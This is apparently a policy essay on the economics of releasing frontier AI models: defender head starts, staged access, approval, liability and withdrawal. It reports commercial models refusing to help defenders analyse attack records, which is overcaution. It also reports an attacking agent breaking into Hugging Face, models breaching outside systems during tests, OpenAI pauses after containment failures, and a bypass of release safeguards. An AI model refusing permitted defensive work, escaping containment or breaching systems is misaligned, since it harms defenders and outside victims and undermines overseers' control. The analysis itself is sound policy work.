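The success rates are also rough. GPT-5.1, a language model, estimated them from test results while playing five different security experts. Nobody knows the true cost of delay to the developer, so the researchers chose a figure from the range in which a limited head start is best. Most importantly for a race, the model has only one developer, so no competitor can release an equally capable AI model to the attacker in week 10.

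### Whom a delay holds back

When a developer withholds a model, attackers may still be able to steal it, buy access through an intermediary or use a rival's product. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares how quickly different groups can find a substitute for the withheld model.

In the illustrative baseline, well-equipped attackers take about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute for a withheld model, and ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years. After a year of withholding, the attackers have a 61% chance of having a substitute and the defenders have a 50% chance, so the restriction delays defenders longer than the attackers it is meant to stop. But it may delay casual criminals the longest, because they have few other ways to get such a model. Whether withholding helps depends largely on how much harm these criminals would do.

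A head start for chosen defenders works only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public. Commey gives the probability of this as:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which chosen defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years. In the baseline, μ is 2.5 and λ is 0.95, so a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and attackers are quick (λ = 4), the same head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and making it unlimited would hardly raise that figure.

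Commey compares four policies: permanent controlled access, a head start followed by open weights, immediate open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with almost no safeguards. In the baseline, a head start of 1.72 years is best, but Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation because the calculation limited the head start to two years. Immediate open weights with safeguards rank a close second. Downloaders can remove the safeguards, but some casual criminals won't.

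When Commey varied 13 of the assumptions together, open weights with safeguards were best in 44% of cases, a head start in 31%, controlled access in 18% and nearly unrestricted weights in 7%. These percentages are shares of the cases Commey chose to examine, not the probability that each policy is right. Controlled access was best in 32% of cases with a wider range of assumptions and in 8% with a narrower range.

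Some evidence suggests that substitutes arrive quickly. Commey cites a July 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, which found that the best open-weight models matched the cybersecurity performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Attackers might well be able to download an equally good model before a 24-week head start (about five and a half months) ends. But even if an open-weight model matches a closed one on tests, a criminal group may not be able to use it effectively. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July, only 11 days after it opened access through its own computers, but recommended running the model on at least 64 specialized chips.

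The break-in at Hugging Face showed how restrictions can slow defenders. The company's staff tried to use commercial models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking agent, but the models refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. One case can't show how often this happens, but it supports Commey's suggestion that important defenders should arrange access to a suitable model before an emergency.

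### The staged release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 through a program called Project Glasswing. The company thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. One partner was Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws before the public could use the model, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

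Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, at most ten weeks later. At Commey's baseline rates, a ten-week head start would give the chosen defenders only a 35% chance of being protected in time. Ten weeks is also less than half of the 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues calculated.

But the June release did not end the head start completely, because Fable passed risky requests to a weaker model and only a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers received Mythos 5. Anthropic could therefore sell most of the model's abilities without offering its hacking skills to everyone. Neither economic model includes this option, because in both, attackers get the full model on the day of its public release. This approach depends on the safeguards, which is why the government suspended Fable and Mythos 5 three days after the release, when a way around them was reported.

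Mozilla's repairs are good evidence that a head start can produce useful work. They don't show that it prevented attacks, because nobody can know how many of the 271 flaws criminals would have found. They also don't show what happened to organizations outside the program. A small software company without access had the same flaws in its products as before, and perhaps less time to fix them once other developers caught up. OpenAI released Astra, which can also break into well-protected systems, in early September, before a 24-week head start from April would have ended. OpenAI also limited its model's strongest hacking functions, so competition did not immediately give everyone the capabilities Anthropic had withheld.

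### What developers do under pressure

OpenAI wrote in its safety policy in April 2025 that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the policy the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and in August it announced that it was rewriting the policy.

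Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. One argument for it is that if criminals can already use a rival's dangerous model, strict safeguards on a similar one may prevent little harm while turning away honest customers. But if several companies have such a clause, one careless release can loosen safeguards across the industry. The clause shows that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its standards, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has ever lowered them. Because OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, outsiders have some chance of learning about one.

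There is less evidence that testing has become shorter. The Decoder mentions reports from April 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Competition is a plausible reason, but OpenAI had also automated some of its tests, and faster reviews aren't necessarily worse. To show that competition was responsible, researchers would need to know what testers had skipped and whether reviews became shorter when a rival was about to launch.

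There is also some evidence that companies favor product development over safety work. Figueroa and colleagues recount that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks. The team never received them, and OpenAI later disbanded it. A former leader of the team complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This fits their model, in which resources spent investigating harm can't be used for development, but a company without rivals might have made the same choice to save money.

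OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the best evidence on the other side. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes its two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in. The company stopped reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards successful actions, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the paper was published. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. The new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

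Anthropic did not follow, arguing that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were delaying some releases or giving partners access first, but neither had stopped developing stronger models. They had also signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier," with other leading developers.

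In September, Sam Altman talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI paused for a second time from September 20 to October 1, after another containment failure, and this was again its own decision. The accord that Altman and others signed at the White House on September 29 did not include a pause.

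These pauses disprove the strongest claim about the race, that competition prevents any leading developer from stopping. They are weaker evidence that a developer would make a large sacrifice for safety. Both were short and followed failures that had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems, so the company had practical reasons to stop and repair them. Astra still reached customers about two weeks after OpenAI announced the first pause. Stronger evidence would be a developer holding back a finished model for months, without an embarrassing incident, while a competitor sold a similar one. Anthropic came closest when it held back Mythos in April, but it was ahead of its rivals in hacking ability at the time, so it had less to lose by waiting.

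### Why drug companies can wait longer

Drug companies also race to be first, yet they spend years on trials. One reason is that patents protect them from copies. An American patent normally lasts 20 years from the application date, and companies usually apply long before they know whether a drug works. A company that applies 12 years before approval would have only eight years of protection left when sales begin. Since 1984, American law has let companies recover up to five years of the time lost to trials and FDA review, as long as the patent then expires within 14 years of approval. The company in this example could therefore have 13 years of protected sales.

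The FDA also gives new drugs a period of exclusivity that doesn't depend on patents. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the agency generally won't accept an application for a generic copy for five years, or four if the generic company challenges a patent. It can't approve a close copy of a biological medicine, such as an antibody, for 12 years. Drugs for rare diseases get seven years of protection for that use.

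A rival can still develop a different drug for the same disease, but it needs approval too, so it can't win by skipping the trials. The approval requirement resembles the common rule in Gan's model, except that it sets a standard of evidence instead of a speed. In the two-period example, the firm skips the test partly because its rival might launch without testing. If both had to test, the firm's 30% risk of losing the market would probably fall.

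AI developers have neither kind of protection. They can patent some inventions and keep their weights secret, but a rival can usually reach similar abilities with its own methods. A five-year ban on copies would outlast several generations of models. A developer that spends an extra six months on tests can't get those months back at the end of the model's life, because customers will have already moved on to a better one.

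## Combining approval, liability and withdrawal

An approval rule can stop a firm from skipping a test to beat its rivals, but the firm still decides which products are worth testing. Liability and the prospect of withdrawal affect that decision. A government has to choose the three rules together, because each one changes how strict the others should be.

### The best mix

Henry and colleagues show that a firm may test too many products or too few, even when a regulator sets the approval and withdrawal standards at the levels that are best for society. Which one happens depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to other people.

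If the firm captures nearly all the benefit, it tests too many poor prospects. It gains about as much as society does from a success but doesn't pay for the harm if a bad product gets through. Liability corrects this without changing the two standards. Without liability, the regulator would have to discourage poor prospects with standards that are too strict for better products.

If other people receive most of the benefit, the firm tests too few products. Liability would make it test even fewer, so the regulator should drop liability. The regulator should also relax the standards for both approval and withdrawal, because a firm is more willing to pay for tests if approval is easier to get and lasts longer.

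Both cases appear in the two-period example. Suppose the regulator approves every product that passes the test and removes bad ones after one period of sales. Society benefits from testing a product if q, the probability that it is good, is at least 0.29. A firm that earns 6 a period expects a profit of 9.6q + 0.2 from testing, which is positive even if the product is certain to be bad. A bad product has a one-in-five chance of passing and earning 6 before its removal, so its expected revenue is 1.2, more than the test's fee of 1.

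A charge of about 21 for each period a bad product is on sale raises the firm's threshold to 0.29. Under liability alone, no single charge could make the firm test exactly the right products, because the charge also had to stop it from releasing products untested. The approval rule now prevents untested releases. If the regulator exempts products with q above 0.88 from the test, the firm makes society's best choice at every value of q.

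A firm that earns only 1 a period expects 1.6q − 0.8 from testing, so it tests only when q is above 0.5, even without liability. At q = 0.4, the firm doesn't test, and society loses the 2.6 that the test would have been worth.

| Firm's profit per period | Others' gain per period from a good product | Without liability, the firm tests if q is at least | Charge that moves this to 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
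| 10 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.08 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 8.5 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.50 | None |

The regulator could encourage the firm in the last row to test more products by leaving every approved product on sale for both periods. The firm would then test products with q above 0.43. At q = 0.48, society would gain 1.4 instead of nothing. But at q = 0.6, where the firm would have tested anyway, society would lose 2.4 because bad products would stay on sale for longer. A subsidy of one third of the test's fee works better here because it lowers the firm's threshold to 0.29 without keeping any bad product on sale.

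In the example, one lucky pass is enough for approval, which exaggerates the harm from testing poor prospects. In Henry and colleagues' model, the regulator approves a product only when q itself reaches the standard, so the main waste from testing poor prospects is the cost of the tests.

### Aircraft, medicines and ordinary products

Henry and colleagues compare their result with the rules governments use. They rank three kinds of product by how much a good one benefits people other than its maker.

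| Product | Benefit to others | Approval | Withdrawal powers | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary products | Little or none | Little | Little | Important |
| Aircraft | Intermediate | Lenient certification | Some surveillance | Important |
| Medicines | Large | Clinical trials | Some surveillance | Rare |

Liability matters less and approval matters more when the benefit to others is larger, as the theory predicts. Aircraft certification also looks lenient. The Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers certify many parts themselves, and a 2015 government audit found that one company had approved about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX was certified 394 days after its first flight. After two of these planes crashed, Boeing promised the victims' families $100 million, and estimates of its legal costs were closer to $1 billion.

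Medicines fit the theory less well. They bring the largest benefits to others, so the theory predicts lenient approval, but their approval is the strictest of the three. Henry and colleagues reply that regulators are lenient after approval and that research subsidies make strict trials more affordable. Both explanations are plausible, but they make the prediction about leniency hard to disprove. Henry and colleagues also ranked the benefits by their own judgment rather than by measuring them. In *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Supreme Court allowed lawsuits over approved drugs, although the theory favors blocking such lawsuits more for drugs than for the other two.

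AI products would fall in different rows. Most of the benefit of a companion chatbot probably goes to its users and its maker, so it resembles an ordinary product. A model that finds flaws in widely used software also protects people who have never paid for the model.

Governments can also choose something between full liability and none. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that court errors make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages useful activity. They conclude that firms that meet safety standards should sometimes be exempt from liability and sometimes face only smaller penalties.

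### When regulation works better than liability

Henry and colleagues assume the government can collect any charge it sets. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) names four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation, and two of them concern cases where the government can't collect the full charge.

One argument for liability is that a developer usually knows more about its own model than officials do, and liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer. But officials may know more about attackers, and they can compare models from several companies.

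A second factor in choosing between liability and regulation is whether the firm can pay for the harm. A third is whether anyone would sue, since victims may not know who harmed them. Both favor regulating frontier models, because a catastrophe could cost more than a developer is worth and a cyberattack may be impossible to trace to a particular model.

The last is administrative cost. Courts act only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator must also check safe products. Inspecting about five frontier developers is cheap compared with the harm they could do, but inspecting every small company that builds an app on their models would not be.

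Combining regulation and liability often works better than using either alone. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), the regulator can't tell which firms are most dangerous, so it sets one standard for all of them. Suppose an accident would cost $100 million at one firm and $400 million at another. A firm that spends x million dollars on precautions has an accident with probability 1/(1 + x), and victims sue after 64% of accidents.

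| Rule | Safer firm spends | More dangerous firm spends | Total cost of precautions and expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation alone | $14.8 million | $14.8 million | $61.2 million |
| Liability alone | $7 million | $15 million | $59.5 million |
| Both | $9 million | $15 million | $59.0 million |
| Best possible | $9 million | $19 million | $58.0 million |

If the regulator combines an approval standard with liability, it can lower the standard to $9 million, which suits the safer firm, because the threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous firm spend more. If firms could pay for little of the harm, or victims rarely sued, liability would add nothing and the standard would have to stay at $14.8 million.

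In an earlier version of the paper on beta tests, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) similarly conclude that neither an approval requirement nor compulsory testing is enough by itself for AI. When tests are cheap, compulsory testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome, even if developers can't pay for all the harm they cause.

### When to promise not to reopen a decision

A firm may decide against a useful product because it fears a costly withdrawal. Ottaviani and Wickelgren work out when a regulator should promise never to reconsider an approval.

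Suppose a firm that earns 1 a period wants to sell an untested product with q = 0.8, and that withdrawing it would cost the firm 12 in refunds and repairs. If the regulator will remove a bad product after one period, the firm expects to lose 0.6, so it does not release the product. If the regulator promises not to remove the product, the firm earns 2 and society gains 4 on average.

The promise makes sense only if the product is worth having even when nobody can withdraw it (here, q above 0.75) and the firm would not release it without the promise. A firm that earns 6 a period would release the product anyway, so a promise would only protect bad products.

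Compensation works better than a promise if the government can afford it. Paying the firm slightly more than 3 after a withdrawal would persuade it to release the product, and society would gain 7.6 because bad products would still come off the market. A regulator could also promise to withdraw only very harmful products, but outsiders may struggle to tell whether it has applied a lenient standard, whereas they can easily see whether it has reopened a case.

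The power to reopen a decision may also make a firm behave better, because it wants to keep its approval. A merged company, for example, may hold down its prices to show that the merger was harmless. But a firm may deliberately make withdrawal more expensive. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give the example of Facebook, which bought WhatsApp in 2014 and later began to integrate the two services, making a breakup more costly. An AI developer could similarly encourage hospitals and banks to depend on a model before regulators have finished examining it.

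### Whether the assumptions hold for AI

Henry and colleagues assume that everyone sees the test results. Drug companies have to disclose their trials, but AI developers choose much of what they publish. If a firm can secretly run the test three times and report only a pass, a bad product passes 49% of the time instead of 20%. At q = 0.35, a pass on a single test raises the probability that the product is good to 0.71, but a pass from the best of three raises it only to 0.52, below the 0.6 needed for release. If developers can keep results secret, approval should be stricter, and regulators should run the tests or require developers to register them in advance. Developers should also remain liable for hiding bad results, even where the benefits to others would justify dropping other liability.

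The model also assumes that testing is harmless, but in 2026 AI models broke into outside companies' systems during tests. If each test did an average of 2 in harm to outsiders, society should test only products with q of at least 0.38. The firm with a charge of 21 would still test products with q as low as 0.29, because it pays only for harm after release. Developers should therefore be liable for harm during tests, and the most dangerous tests should need separate approval. Releasing more AI models untested would be unwise, even though the same calculation supports it for products in general, because a model that is dangerous to test is probably dangerous to release.

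In Henry and colleagues' model, harm builds up steadily and stops when the product leaves the market. They acknowledge that if the harm happens all at once, a penalty afterward gives the firm no reason to withdraw the product, so a regulator has to order the withdrawal. If the harm is also permanent or too large for the firm to pay for, neither withdrawal nor liability can do much, and approval has to be stricter. This overrides the case for lenient standards when a product benefits many other people, because leniency is safe only if somebody can correct a mistake.

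Competition lowers prices, so each firm captures less of the benefit, which favors less liability and more lenient standards. But a firm in a race also has more reason to skip tests, which favors an approval rule that applies to every competitor. If testing gives a rival a 30% chance of taking the market, the firm that earns 1 a period tests only when q is above 0.77. Applying the rule to the rival would encourage the firm to test, and so would a subsidy, since firms may need help paying for the tests.

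Finally, in the model, a good product is assumed to stay good. At q = 0.5, a pass raises the probability that the product is good to 0.82. If each later update has a 10% chance of turning a good product into a bad one, the probability falls to just under 0.6 after three updates. A single approval is then less reliable, so regulators should depend more on monitoring and on new tests after major changes. But developers can repair a faulty AI model, which favors short suspensions over permanent withdrawal. Figueroa and colleagues limit their analysis mainly to products that are hard to modify, such as asbestos and lead paint.

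### Three releases

The first case is a small update to a chatbot, such as a change to its tone. The developer can restore the old version within a day, and users lose little. If the developer finds and reverses a bad update after a tenth of the first period, the loss in the example is 3 instead of 30. Releasing without the test is then best whenever q is above 0.32, rather than 0.88. Ottaviani and Wickelgren's analysis supports this, because when a change is easy to reverse, a regulator can reasonably allow even some changes that it expects to do slight harm, and learn from the result.

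Such an update should not need approval, because ordinary liability, a gradual rollout and a duty to report serious problems are enough. However, a developer might describe a major change as a small one, or make many small changes that add up to a major one. The exemption should therefore depend on what the model can do. If the update gives the model new tools or greatly improves its results in tests of dangerous abilities, the developer should have to test the model again.

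If a developer offers a model with strong cyber abilities through its own servers, much of the benefit would go to people who don't pay for the model, which by itself favors lenient standards and no liability. But victims may be unable to trace an attack, the developer may be unable to pay for the damage, and switching the model off doesn't return stolen data. The threshold for testing should therefore lie between 0.29, for a fully reversible release, and 0.43, for a permanent one.

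The developer should need approval before general release, and someone outside the company should first test both the model and its safeguards. Chosen defenders could have access earlier. Landolt and colleagues find that the result depends on the gap between the defenders' model and the attackers', rather than on how capable the models are. A developer that passes the tests could face lower damages if something goes wrong, but should remain fully liable for hiding results or removing a promised safeguard.

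The regulator should be able to reopen a model's approval, because people will keep finding new ways around the safeguards. But it could publish a severity scale for bypasses and promise not to suspend the model over minor ones. That would have given Anthropic a clearer rule before it released Claude Fable 5.

If the developer wants to publish the weights of the same model, the rules have to rely almost entirely on approval, because nobody can recall the weights and victims will struggle to show which copy an attacker used. Testers should remove the safeguards and train the model further on harmful tasks, as attackers could. They should also compare the model with open-weight models that people already have, because publishing a similar one may add little danger.

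Under strict approval, a developer that gives its weights away may earn too little from them to pay for the test. If it earned 0.5 a period in the example, it would not pay even if it were certain that the model was good, so requiring it to pay would in effect ban the release. At q = 0.5, however, testing first is worth 2 to society even when release is permanent, so a government or charity should be willing to pay for the test.

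The developer could also offer the model through its servers first and publish the weights later if no serious problem appears. This would let it withdraw the model while evidence comes in, but researchers and small companies would have to wait for a model they can adapt. Even after a long period of offering the model this way, the developer can't know everything people will do once they can remove the safeguards, so it would still need the tests on an unprotected copy before publishing the weights.
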